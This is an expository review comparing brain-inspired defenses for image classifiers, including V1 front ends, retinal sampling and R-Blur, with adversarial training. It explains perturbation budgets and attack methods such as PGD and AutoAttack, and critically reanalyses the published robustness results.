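# Brain-inspired defenses compared with adversarial training: strength and cost

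## What is being compared, and how robustness is measured

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes. Anyone who can inspect such a network can usually make it misclassify an image it had classified correctly by adding an adversarial perturbation, a change too slight for a person to notice. The standard defense, adversarial training, trains the network on images altered in this way. Human vision tolerates these perturbations far better than networks do, although Carlini, Athalye and colleagues note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that people who see an image only briefly appear to be fooled by some of them. A smaller body of work therefore develops brain-inspired defenses, which copy a feature of biological vision into the network in the hope of making it similarly tolerant.

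Which approach does better depends on how far the attacker may change the image and how well the tester searches for a damaging change. Both need exact definitions before scores can be compared.

### Perturbations and budgets

A network receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, a second list of the same length. The perturbation budget ε caps the size of δ. There are several ways to measure that size, so a budget needs a stated norm:

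- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. The attacker may change every number in the image, but none by more than ε.
- The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images.
- The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. One large change costs the attacker as much as many small ones with the same total, so it becomes practical to concentrate on a few pixels.

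An L2 or L1 perturbation budget means little without the image size. An image from CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers. Shifting every number by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an L∞ size of 8/255, an L2 size of about 1.74 and an L1 size of about 96. For a photograph from ImageNet, the larger standard dataset, at the common resolution of 224 by 224 pixels, the same shift has the same L∞ size, but its L2 size is about 12 and its L1 size about 4,700.

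Ordinary image files store each number as one of 256 levels, so one grey level is 1/255 of the range. That gives a common scale for L∞ budgets:

| L∞ budget | Grey levels | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1020 | 0.25 | Small-budget ImageNet tests of brain-inspired networks |
| 1/255 | 1 | Upper end of the same small-budget tests |
| 4/255 | 4 | Usual ImageNet test |
| 8/255 | 8 | Usual CIFAR-10 test |

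In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) adopted the two larger values for their public leaderboard of defenses, along with an L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. They took these thresholds from earlier researchers, who had chosen them so that no change within the budget should alter an image's true class.

The scale spans a factor of 32. At its lower end, a perturbation of 1/1020 is so small that saving it in an ordinary 8-bit file would erase it, because rounding returns every number to its original level. An attacker could use such a perturbation only by writing directly to the network's input, and Carlini and colleagues describe the assumption of such access as common and often implicit. Tests at this budget can still show how sensitive a network is, but they hardly represent a practical threat.

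### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to lower its loss L, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct class y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that objective:

> minimize over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

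The inner maximum is the worst loss that an attacker with budget ε can cause on training image x. The outer minimum is over the network's weights, and it keeps the average of those worst losses low. No formula gives the inner maximum, so the trainer approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the image in small steps to raise the loss while keeping the total change within ε.

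For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 grey levels and seven steps of 2 levels each. One training step starts with a batch of images, and the trainer moves each image to a random point within its budget. The trainer then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows for every number in the image whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. Under an L∞ budget only the sign of that gradient matters, and every number moves by the full step size α:

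> x′ ← Π[ x′ + α · sign(∇L(θ, x′, y)) ]

The projection Π moves any value that leaves its allowed interval back to the nearest endpoint. For example, a pixel value of 100 in the original image may range from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 105 and the gradient is positive, it moves to 107. A second positive gradient would move it to 109, so the projection returns it to 108. The value may decrease later, because the other pixels are also changing and the gradient changes with them. After seven rounds, the trainer updates the network's weights as usual, using the perturbed images and their true labels. Each round needs its own forward and backward pass, which is why the method takes extra compute.

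Danskin's theorem justifies updating the weights on perturbed images as though they were ordinary data. For a smooth loss, the gradient at the exact inner maximum gives a direction that lowers the whole objective. Real networks do not meet these conditions exactly, because their loss has kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues therefore use the theorem as motivation and experiments to support the claim that the procedure works.

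### Brain-inspired defenses

Adversarial training has a budget and a norm written into it. The brain-inspired defenses do not, and their designers intervene at quite different points.

A V1 front end replaces the first stage of a network with a fixed imitation of primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness* (Su and Kempe, 2023) describes VOneNet's front end as a combination of Gabor filters (striped patches that respond to edges of a particular orientation and scale), nonlinearities modelled on V1's simple and complex cells, and random noise. The noise grows with the response because, in the V1 neurons of awake monkeys, the variance of the spike count roughly equals its mean. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) describes EVNet, which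 places a model of the retina and the thalamic relay between eye and cortex before the V1 stage.

Retinal sampling changes the image before the network receives it. The eye resolves fine detail only near the point of fixation. *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* (2023) introduces R-Blur, which imitates this by blurring the image and reducing its colour saturation according to distance from a chosen point.

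Feedback defenses are based on the idea that the brain checks its interpretation of a scene against an internal model of how scenes produce images. Huang, Gornet and colleagues (2020) applied this idea in *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback*, which introduces CNN-F. CNN-F adds a backward generative path to a convolutional network and alternates between forward and backward passes to find an interpretation consistent with the input.

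Neural-data regularization changes the training signal but not the architecture. Experimenters record how an animal's or a person's brain responds to a set of images, then train the network on two losses at once, one for classification errors and one for the mismatch between its internal responses and the recordings. The network doesn't need recordings at test time.

### Attacks as measuring instruments

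Robust accuracy at a given budget is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every perturbation within that budget. Nobody can compute it exactly for a network of useful size; Croce and colleagues note that this is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Testers instead run an attack and count the images the network still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound, because a better attack might have succeeded where this one failed, so a high score can come from a strong defense or a weak attack.

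The usual test is white-box, meaning the attacker knows the network's full architecture and weights. PGD is the default attack, but it can fail for reasons unrelated to the network's robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blame two features in particular, its fixed step size and the standard cross-entropy loss. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by a thousand changes none of its decisions, but its confidence in the correct class may then round to exactly 1. In that case the computed gradient of the cross-entropy loss is exactly 0, so PGD doesn't change the input.

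AutoAttack, their remedy, combines four attacks with settings that stay the same for every network:

- a version of PGD that shortens its own steps when progress stalls, run on the cross-entropy loss;
- the same version run on a ratio of score differences, which rescaling the scores cannot flatten;
- FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the class;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and tries random changes, keeping those that help.

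An image counts as robust only if all four of AutoAttack's attacks fail on it. The variety matters because an obstacle that stops one attack may not stop another. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimal test for a new defense, and its scores should be read that way.

An adaptive attack is one that a person designs for the defense under test. Carlini and colleagues argue that existing attacks with default settings are not enough, because their inventors tuned them on older defenses. The tester has to work out why those attacks might fail on this network and then adapt the attack to overcome the problem. For instance, if a preprocessing stage has no usable gradient, the attacker can run it normally in the forward direction and substitute a smooth approximation when computing gradients. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) worked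 through thirteen published defenses one at a time and concluded that this work cannot be automated.

Two of the brain-inspired families are prone to this kind of problem. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, warn that a defense that repeatedly feeds its output back in as input behaves like an extremely deep network, whose gradients can vanish or explode. Feedback networks have this structure. V1 front ends typically include noise, so each pass through the network yields a different gradient, and the gradient from a single pass can be a poor estimate of the direction in which the expected loss rises.

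A made-up case shows how badly this can go. Suppose the true gradient at some pixel is +1 and the noise adds a bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 5. One draw then has the correct sign about 58% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss, and PGD under an L∞ budget uses nothing but the sign. The attacker wanders, few images fall, and the network appears robust even where damaging perturbations exist. The mean of 20 draws has the correct sign about 81% of the time. Averaging of this kind goes by the name of expectation over transformation. With f₁ to fₙ standing for the same network under n independent draws of noise, the attacker uses

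> ∇E[f(x)] ≈ (1/n) · [ ∇f₁(x) + … + ∇fₙ(x) ]

Croce and Hein average 20 gradients at each step when they attack randomized defenses. Su and Kempe average 10 in their PGD tests and use the version of AutoAttack meant for random networks. Croce and colleagues think averaging is sometimes not enough. They also note that a random network may classify the same image differently from one run to the next, which changes even the definition of robust accuracy. They therefore barred such networks from RobustBench. The ban covers V1 front ends that keep their noise at test time, so readers have to judge the quality of each attack on them case by case.

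Athalye and colleagues mention some easily checked signs that an attack has stalled: a single-step attack outperforms a many-step one, a gradient-free attack outperforms one with full access to the model, or accuracy stays above zero however large the perturbation budget grows.

### Ordinary damage

Fog, motion blur and sensor noise also degrade images, but no one selects them to fool a particular network. The standard test is ImageNet-C, which *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) credits to Hendrycks and Dietterich. It applies 15 types of common corruption at five severities each, covering noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10. The score is plain accuracy, averaged over types and severities.

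These corruptions are visible, and most change the image far more than the budgets above allow. However, they test the average case, while adversarial attacks test the worst case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, but an attacker who searches for it may find it immediately. A good corruption score is therefore not evidence of a good adversarial score. The reverse inference is also unsafe, because a perturbation of four grey levels is very different from a corruption such as fog.

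### Why the budget has to be named

A robustness curve plots robust accuracy against the budget. The figures below are invented, for two imaginary networks under the same L∞ attack.

| L∞ budget | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean accuracy) | 76% | 62% |
| 1/1020 | 64% | 60% |
| 1/255 | 40% | 54% |
| 4/255 | 2% | 33% |

A tester who stops at a budget of 1/1020 would report that A is more robust than B, by four points. One who tests at 1/255 would report the opposite, and both would have measured correctly. At 4/255, A has almost no accuracy left. A leads at 1/1020 only because it started with higher accuracy. By that budget it has already lost 12 points, while B has lost only 2.

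Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, use a similar pair of hypothetical curves to argue against ranking defenses at one budget. They add that the norm also matters, because a network that resists small changes spread over the whole image may be much weaker against large changes to a few pixels. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) points out that comparing the areas under the curves instead is unfair when networks differ in clean accuracy, because the area depends on that accuracy.

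The choice of budget matters especially for brain-inspired defenses. Testers can evaluate an adversarially trained network at the ε used in its training, but a bank of Gabor filters implies no particular ε, so they have to choose one. Unless one network's curve lies above the other's at every budget, their robustness ranking depends on the budget chosen.

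## Direct comparisons on ImageNet: V1 front ends against an adversarially trained ResNet-50

Two papers compare V1 front ends with adversarial training on ImageNet. *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (Dapello, Marques and colleagues, 2020) introduced VOneNet. *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2025) added a more detailed model of the retina and thalamus and tested it over a wider range of budgets. Tiago Marques is an author of both, so the developers were testing their own designs. Both papers build on ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer convolutional network, and compare the result with a single adversarially trained ResNet-50.

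The idea for VOneNet, a network with a model of V1 built in, came from a correlation. Dapello and colleagues measured how well the internal responses of 30 existing networks predicted recordings from 102 neurons in macaque V1, then attacked each network with very small perturbations. The networks that predicted the neurons better also kept more of their accuracy (r = 0.85). Three of the 30 had been adversarially trained, and those three predicted V1 better than any of the others, although their training had involved no brain data. Without them, the correlation was still 0.73.

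### The VOneBlock

In VOneNet, a front end called the VOneBlock replaces ResNet-50's first convolution and the normalization, rectification and pooling that follow it. The VOneBlock's weights stay fixed during training.

The block starts by sliding 512 Gabor filters over the image. Each filter is 25 pixels square and reads only one of the three colour channels. Mathematically it is a striped grating that fades out towards its edges:

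> G(x, y) = 1/(2πσ₁σ₂) · exp[ −½(x′²/σ₁² + y′²/σ₂²) ] · cos(2πf·x′ + φ)

The coordinates x′ and y′ are x and y rotated to the filter's orientation. The frequency f sets how fine the stripes are, the phase φ shifts them within the patch, and σ₁ and σ₂ set the patch's width and height. Dapello and colleagues drew the orientations, frequencies and patch shapes at random from distributions that physiologists had published for V1 neurons. Those distributions use degrees of visual angle, so they had to assume an image width and chose 8 degrees. The filters move four pixels at a time and turn a 224-by-224 image into 512 maps of 56 by 56 responses.

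Half of the channels then behave like simple cells and half like complex cells. A simple cell sets negative responses to zero. A complex cell combines the filter's response r₀ with the response r₉₀ of the same filter after a quarter-cycle shift of its stripes:

> simple: max(0, r)
>
> complex: √(r₀² + r₉₀²) / √2

A simple cell therefore responds only when light and dark fall in the right places under its stripes. A complex cell responds to an edge of the right orientation and scale anywhere in its patch.

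The last stage adds noise. The block rescales the responses so that they average 0.324, the mean number of spikes a V1 neuron fires in 25 milliseconds of viewing. It then adds Gaussian noise to each response, with variance equal to the response. For a response of 0.324, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.57, so it is larger than a typical signal. The designers chose Gaussian noise partly because simulating real spike counts exactly, as whole numbers, would have broken the gradient and made the network look more robust than it was. The noise stays on during training and testing.

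After the block undoes the rescaling, a small trained layer compresses the 512 maps to the 64 that the rest of ResNet-50 takes as input. Training then proceeds as usual on unaltered ImageNet images.

### What EVNet puts in front of it

EVNet adds a SubcorticalBlock before the VOneBlock to model the retina and the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), the thalamic relay. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* describes an earlier version with a noiseless retinal stage and tests it on small images with common corruptions, but not against adversarial attacks.

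The SubcorticalBlock runs two pathways in parallel, named after two types of LGN cell. The parvocellular pathway has three channels that compare colours (red against green, green against red, blue against yellow). The magnocellular pathway has a single colourless channel and pools over a wider area. Both apply the same sequence of operations:

1. Light adaptation subtracts the image's mean intensity from every value and divides by that mean. Doubling every pixel value leaves the output unchanged.
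2. A difference-of-Gaussians filter weighs a small centre against a broader surround, so the output reflects local differences in light more than its absolute level.
3. Contrast normalization divides each response by (c₅₀ + local contrast)ⁿ, where c₅₀ and n are constants. This compresses responses in high-contrast regions.
4. A generator adds noise with a variance below the mean response, as in recordings from subcortical cells. The VOneBlock then adds correspondingly less, so that the total variance still equals the mean.

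Piper and colleagues set most of the constants with an automated search that matched six measured properties of LGN cells, such as the radii of centre and surround. The search did not take robustness into account. They also changed the VOneBlock slightly, using a 7-degree field of view, finer gratings and a 50-millisecond spike count, and retrained VOneNet with these changes as a baseline. Their VOneNet scores therefore differ slightly from the 2020 scores.

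### The attack

Both teams ran white-box PGD attacks on 5,000 images from the ImageNet validation set. Each attack took 64 steps of size ε/32, enough to move twice the perturbation limit ε. Against the noisy networks, the attack averaged 10 gradients at each step.

Dapello and colleagues attacked at six budgets, two in each norm: 1/1020 and 1/255 in L∞, 0.15 and 0.6 in L2, and 40 and 160 in L1. They chose these budgets by their effect on undefended networks. At the lower budget in each norm, those networks differed usefully from one another, and the upper budget, four times larger, brings them close to chance. The budgets are very small; spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image, an L2 budget of 0.6 changes each pixel's channel values by about 0.4 of a grey level, and an L1 budget of 160 changes them by less than 0.3.

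The adversarially trained network had learned to resist L∞ perturbations of 4/255. The two L∞ tests used one sixteenth and one quarter of that.

### VOneNet's results

| Network | Clean accuracy | Mean over six attacks | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.6% | 16.4% | 59.2 |
| VOneResNet50 | 71.7% | 51.1% | 20.6 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 62.4% | 52.3% | 10.1 |

The front end more than triples the plain network's robust accuracy without using adversarial images, but it is still 1.2 points behind adversarial training. In their abstract, Dapello and colleagues claim a 3% lead over the best existing methods on a "conglomerate benchmark", which averages the attack score with accuracy on common corruptions. VOneResNet50's lead comes entirely from the corruption half, where it beats the adversarially trained network by 7.7 points. However, they chose the 4/255 network from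 a public library because it did best on this same combined measure.

The six-attack mean also hides a crossing. Dapello and colleagues published VOneResNet50's score at each budget:

| Norm | Lower budget | Upper budget |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 61.9% | 30.3% |
| L2 | 65.3% | 44.3% |
| L1 | 64.2% | 40.4% |
| Mean | 63.8% | 38.3% |

The paper gives only the overall mean and a set of curves for the adversarially trained network, but the mean is enough to bound its average accuracy at the lower and upper budgets. An attack should not raise accuracy, so the network can average at most about 62.4%, its clean accuracy, at the three lower budgets. To reach 52.3% overall, it must then average at least 42.2% at the three upper ones. (The 5,000 attacked images may be slightly easier or harder than the full set, which could shift both bounds by a point or so.) VOneResNet50 therefore leads at the lower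 budgets and trails at the upper ones. Like the imaginary network A compared with B in the previous section, it starts with much higher clean accuracy, here by 9.3 points, and loses it faster.

Dapello and colleagues interpret the curves more favorably, reporting that VOneResNet50 stays ahead of the adversarially trained ResNet-50 over a considerable range of budgets, particularly in L1. That is plausible, since L∞ training never shows a network the large changes to a few pixels that an L1 budget permits. They also estimate that VOneResNet50 withstands perturbations about four times as large as plain ResNet-50 does at the same accuracy. Plain ResNet-50 has almost no accuracy left at 1/255, so a fourfold shift would put VOneResNet50's collapse at about 4/255, the usual ImageNet test budget. In their discussion, they concede that adversarial training remains the strongest defense against the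 kind of attack it trains on.

### Checks on the attack

VOneResNet50's internal noise could make it look more robust than it is by giving PGD poor gradient estimates. Dapello and colleagues tested this by averaging 10 gradients per step instead of using one. Accuracy at 1/255 fell from 36.4% to 30.3%, so about six points of the apparent robustness had come from poor gradient estimates.

They then searched for stronger attack settings on a subset of 500 images. With steps of ε/8 and 128 gradients at each step, accuracy at 1/255 fell from 29.15% to 26.0%. Running 1,000 steps lowered it by only another half point, and restarting from several random points didn't help. Plain ResNet-50 scored 0.8% on the same images. Accuracy also fell to zero as the budget grew, and attacks with many steps lowered accuracy more than attacks with one, so two of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues describe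 were absent. As a further control, they switched off the noise and tried a different attack that searches along the network's decision boundary, which gave nearly the same scores as PGD.

Piper and colleagues ran fewer checks on EVNet. The attack stopped improving after about 32 steps, and raising the number of averaged gradients from 10 to 64 lowered accuracy only slightly.

This is more careful testing than many defenses get from their inventors, so the small-budget gains are probably real. The three points of accuracy that better attack settings removed at 1/255 still matter, because some gaps between the defenses are smaller.

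### EVNet's results by budget

Piper and colleagues kept the six budgets and added two larger ones for each norm. Every number below is a mean over three trained copies of the network.

| Norm | Budget | ResNet-50 | VOneResNet50 | EVResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 (clean accuracy) | 75.4% | 72.9% | 70.4% |
| L∞ | 1/1020 | 23.4% | 62.6% | 62.7% |
| L∞ | 1/255 | 0.4% | 30.4% | 38.8% |
| L∞ | 4/255 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
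| L∞ | 16/255 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 0.15 | 37.2% | 66.2% | 65.1% |
| L2 | 0.6 | 1.8% | 42.3% | 48.0% |
| L2 | 2.4 | 0.2% | 4.2% | 7.4% |
| L2 | 9.6 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L1 | 40 | 33.6% | 64.5% | 64.0% |
| L1 | 160 | 1.7% | 37.3% | 44.5% |
| L1 | 640 | 0.2% | 3.9% | 6.0% |
| L1 | 2560 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At the smallest budget in each norm, the subcortical stage makes almost no difference. It helps most at the second budget, where it adds 5.7 to 8.4 points to VOneNet's accuracy. At the third, both front ends have nearly failed, and EVNet's lead in L2 and L1 is uncertain because its score had a standard deviation of 1.8 points across training runs. At the largest budgets, neither front end classifies anything correctly. Plain ResNet-50 stays at 0.2%, or about ten images, probably because the attack stalls on those images whatever the budget.

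The paper's text lists the L2 budgets as 0.15, 0.6, 1.2 and 2.4, but its results table lists them as 0.15, 0.6, 2.4 and 9.6. The table is more likely to be right, because the budgets for the other two norms increase by a factor of four each time, and accuracy in L2 falls from one column to the next much as it does in L1. This discrepancy doesn't affect the L∞ results.

The EVNet front end also improves other networks at small budgets. At 1/255, it raises the accuracy of EfficientNet-B0, a compact image classifier, from 2.0% to 31.1%, and that of CORnet-Z, a shallow network modelled on the visual cortex, from 0.7% to 19.0%. Piper and colleagues attacked these versions only at the six smaller budgets and had no adversarially trained version of either network for comparison.

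They also don't print the adversarially trained ResNet-50's score at each budget, but the RobustBench leaderboard provides a good estimate at 4/255. Its copy on PyPI, the public index of Python software, includes a ResNet-50 from the library that Dapello and colleagues used, very probably the same network. That model has 62.56% clean accuracy and 29.22% accuracy at 4/255 under AutoAttack. EVResNet50 keeps 3.0% at that budget under PGD alone, which is an easier test than AutoAttack, so the true gap is probably wider than these 26 points.

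### How the average sets the ranking

Piper and colleagues report a twelve-budget mean for the adversarially trained network, 31.3%, and Dapello and colleagues a six-budget mean, 52.3%. If both figures describe the same public checkpoint, the mean over the six stronger budgets follows by subtraction:

> (12 × 31.3 − 6 × 52.3) / 6 = 61.8 / 6 ≈ 10.3%

The assumption is reasonable because both papers describe a ResNet-50 trained at 4/255 with 62.4% clean accuracy, and their attack settings match. Still, the 10.3% is derived, and neither paper reports it. The front ends' means over the stronger budgets are averages of the scores in the larger table above.

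| Budgets in the average | VOneResNet50 | EVResNet50 | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weakest | 50.5% | 53.8% | 52.3% |
| All twelve | 26.1% | 28.3% | 31.3% |
| Six strongest | 1.6% | 2.7% | 10.3% |

EVNet is 1.5 points ahead of the adversarially trained ResNet-50, 3.0 points behind or 7.6 points behind, and the rows differ only in which attacks are included in the mean. Piper and colleagues used all twelve budgets for their main comparison, which puts EVNet behind. With the older six-budget benchmark, they could have reported a win over adversarial training on attacks alone. The 53.8% appears in their paper only in a comparison of EVNet variants, with a warning that it isn't comparable with the main results.

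The headline measure here is again a composite, the Robustness Score, which averages accuracy under attack, on common corruptions and on domain shifts (images in other styles, such as sketches and cartoons). EVResNet50 scores 36.1% and the adversarially trained network 34.4%. The adversarially trained network is ahead by 3.0 points under attack and 1.4 on domain shifts, but EVResNet50 scores higher overall because of its lead on corruptions, which also decided the result for VOneNet.

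The leaderboard figure also helps show where adversarial training's advantage at the six strongest budgets comes from. The adversarially trained network's scores at those budgets add up to 61.8 points, and EVNet's add up to 16.4. If the adversarially trained network scores at least 29.2% at 4/255, that budget accounts for at least 26 of the 45 points between them. Its other five scores can then average no more than about 6.5%, compared with 2.7% for EVNet. So most of the lead comes from the one norm and budget on which the network was trained, and L∞ training helps much less against large L2 and L1 perturbations.

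### One opponent, one attack

The weakest part of both comparisons is the choice of baseline. The front ends do best at budgets of one grey level or less, but the ResNet-50 they are compared with was trained to resist perturbations of four grey levels, which lowered its clean accuracy by 13 points. The natural baseline would be a ResNet-50 adversarially trained at a small budget. Training at an L2 budget of 0.5, for instance, leaves ResNet-50 with about 73% clean accuracy, slightly above VOneResNet50's. Neither team tested such a network, so the near-tie at small budgets is weak evidence of how well adversarial training could do if it were aimed at those budgets.

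The adversarially trained ResNet-50 is also old. It dates from 2019 and ranks 27th of the 29 defended networks on the PyPI copy of the ImageNet leaderboard, whose entries run to 2024. Another ResNet-50, from 2020, has 34.96% robust accuracy at 4/255 and 64.02% clean accuracy. The top entry, a much larger transformer, has 59.68% robust and 78.62% clean accuracy. Comparing it with a ResNet-50 would be unfair to the front ends, since its size explains part of the difference. But low clean accuracy, the 2019 network's main weakness in these tests, is no longer typical of adversarial training.

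Both papers also relied on PGD and neither ran AutoAttack, so the weaknesses that Croce and Hein found in PGD apply to both. A weak attack probably overstates the robustness of the front ends more, because they use noise and the adversarially trained network does not. Even a small overstatement could erase EVNet's 1.5-point lead across the six weakest budgets. The result at 4/255 is more reliable, because a better attack could only lower EVNet's 3.0% accuracy.

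## Developers' own tests of retinal sampling, feedback and training on neural data

The developers of VOneNet and EVNet compared their networks with an adversarially trained one, but developers of other brain-inspired defenses often compare theirs only with a similar network that lacks the new mechanism. This comparison can show that the mechanism has an effect and, if the developers remove one part at a time, which part matters. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect is, because the developers also choose the attack and the budgets, and a weak attack or a convenient budget can make a small gain look large.

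### Uneven sampling

Reddy, Pant and colleagues (2020), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, tested two ways of giving a network the eye's uneven view of a scene. (Later papers cite the first author as Vuyyuru.)

The retinal-fixations model resamples the image before the network receives it. It samples densely around a fixation point and more sparsely farther out, then lays the samples out on a grid of the original size, which enlarges the area around the fixation point and shrinks the periphery. At test time, the network classifies five such versions, one fixated on the centre and four nearer the corners, and averages the class scores.

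The cortical-fixations model imitates the range of receptive-field sizes in V1. (A neuron's receptive field is the part of the visual field it responds to.) The model crops four squares around the fixation point, from 40 to 240 pixels wide, and resizes them all to 40 by 40. Each square goes through its own branch of the network, and a final layer combines the branches. Reddy and colleagues chose the number of filters so that the four branches together take about as much computation to run as an ordinary ResNet.

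Averaging over several views can improve a classifier on its own, so the researchers added a control that applies an ordinary network to five plain crops of the image. Retinal sampling did not reduce accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images, where the retinal model scored 62.9%, the control 61.3%, a plain ResNet-18 59.5% and the cortical model 56.3%.

Most of the attacks ran on ImageNet10, a set of ten hand-picked ImageNet classes. The usual attack was PGD with five steps of ε/3, compared with 64 steps in the V1 papers. At L∞ budgets up to 0.02 (about 5/255), the two mechanisms beat the better baseline by roughly 0 to 30 points, depending on the attack. Gains were largest for L∞ attacks and smallest for L1 attacks. At larger budgets, neither mechanism made a significant difference.

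Few of the scores behind these gains are reported as numbers, and those that are need careful interpretation. The retinal model kept 84.0% accuracy at 0.005, 60.0% at 0.01 and 23.6% at 0.02, but an attack counted as successful only if it pushed the true class out of the network's top three. With ten classes, a random ranking would score 30% on this test. In another test, the attacker had the harder goal of making the network choose one particular wrong class with at least 80% confidence. At 0.005, that attack left the retinal model with 56% accuracy on a subset of the images. Any image that failed this test was also misclassified in the ordinary sense, so ordinary robust accuracy on that subset was at most 56%, and the 84.0% figure gives much too favorable an impression.

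Reddy and colleagues also looked for signs that their attack had stalled. PGD did at least as well as a single-step attack and far better than perturbations made for a plain ResNet and transferred to the new models. Accuracy fell to zero or close to it at a budget of 0.5. They tried one gradient-free attack on only one picture and an attack with substitute gradients on only two. They also tried the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest L2 perturbation that changes the class. A plain ResNet still scored 69.2% under it, which suggests that the attack was much weaker than it should have been, so the retinal model's 81% in the same test is little evidence of robustness.

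In one ablation, the researchers reduced the resolution evenly across the image and then enlarged the image again. Robustness fell below the better baseline, so the benefit of retinal sampling must come from its unevenness, not from the loss of detail alone. In the cortical model, separate branches that all used the same scale didn't help, blurring helped a little, and the coarsest branch alone gave part of the gain. Applying retinal sampling and then cortical sampling produced no more robustness than either one alone.

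The comparison with adversarial training covers only CIFAR-10 and uses the public network of Mądry and colleagues, which did better throughout. At an L∞ budget of 0.05 (about 13/255), it kept 31.3% accuracy under a five-step attack that reduced all the other networks to about 0%. It was also a wider ResNet than the ResNet-20 used for the retinal and cortical models, so training may not explain the whole gap. CIFAR-10 is a poor test of retinal sampling because a 32-pixel image has little periphery.

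### Blur, noise and a moving gaze

R-Blur leaves every pixel in place and lowers the quality of the periphery instead. Muhammad Shah and Bhiksha Raj describe its steps in *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the image, as a stand-in for the random firing of photoreceptors.
2. Make one colour copy and one grey copy.
3. Compute each pixel's distance from the fixation point (x₀, y₀) as a fraction of the visual field's width W: e = max(|x − x₀|, |y − y₀|) / W.
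4. Convert that distance into an acuity D for colour and another for grey, using curves that approximate human vision.
5. Blur each copy with a Gaussian whose width at each pixel is 0.05 · W · (1 − D). On a 224-pixel image the blur reaches a standard deviation of about 11 pixels.
6. Average the two copies, weighting each by its acuity, so that colour dominates near the fixation point and grey farther out.

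The distance used in step 3 makes the zones square instead of round, so blurring a whole zone at once is fast. During training, the fixation point is random. At test time, a model of human gaze called DeepGaze-III picks five fixation points, and the classifier averages its scores over them.

Shah and Raj tested R-Blur against 25 steps of Auto-PGD, AutoAttack's self-adjusting version of PGD, at L∞ budgets of 0.002, 0.004 and 0.008 (about 0.5, 1 and 2 grey levels) and at several L2 budgets. They used an 18-layer ResNet on ImageNet and on Ecoset, a dataset of photographs in 565 everyday categories. At an L∞ budget of 0.002, the accuracy of plain networks fell to about 10%, while R-Blur kept 35 to 44%. At 0.004, the plain networks fell to zero and R-Blur kept 18 to 22%.

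The adversarially trained model compared with R-Blur is a better choice than the one in the V1 papers, because it has the same architecture as R-Blur's classifier and was trained with a perturbation budget of 0.008, which matches the largest L∞ budget in the test. The scores under attack below are averages over the Auto-PGD tests.

| Network | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | Ecoset, clean | Ecoset, attacked |
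|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet | 70.3% | 0.1% | 71.2% | 0.8% |
| Retinal sampling (Reddy) | 67.7% | 2.2% | 71.1% | 4.5% |
| VOneBlock | 68.7% | 11.9% | 72.0% | 16.1% |
| R-Blur | 60.5% | 17.2% | 63.3% | 23.8% |
| Adversarial training | 61.3% | 43.5% | 61.1% | 47.5% |

R-Blur is the most robust of the brain-inspired defenses here, but it loses about as much clean accuracy as adversarial training and gains much less robustness. On ImageNet, the adversarially trained network is slightly ahead on clean images and 26 points ahead under attack. On Ecoset, R-Blur is 2 points ahead on clean images but 24 points behind under attack. Shah and Raj acknowledge the large gap. They trained and tested the other brain-inspired defenses themselves, using the original developers' code. Retinal sampling's low score in their tests is consistent with the suspicion that its developers' five-step attack was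 too easy.

The tests include serious precautions. Shah and Raj drew R-Blur's noise once and kept it fixed, so the attacker faced a deterministic network. Doubling the number of steps lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points, and averaging ten gradients made no difference. However, Shah and Raj helped the defense by computing the fixation points on the clean image and keeping them there during the attack, so the attacker could not move them. In use, the gaze model would run on the perturbed image, and an attacker might gain by steering the gaze towards an uninformative corner.

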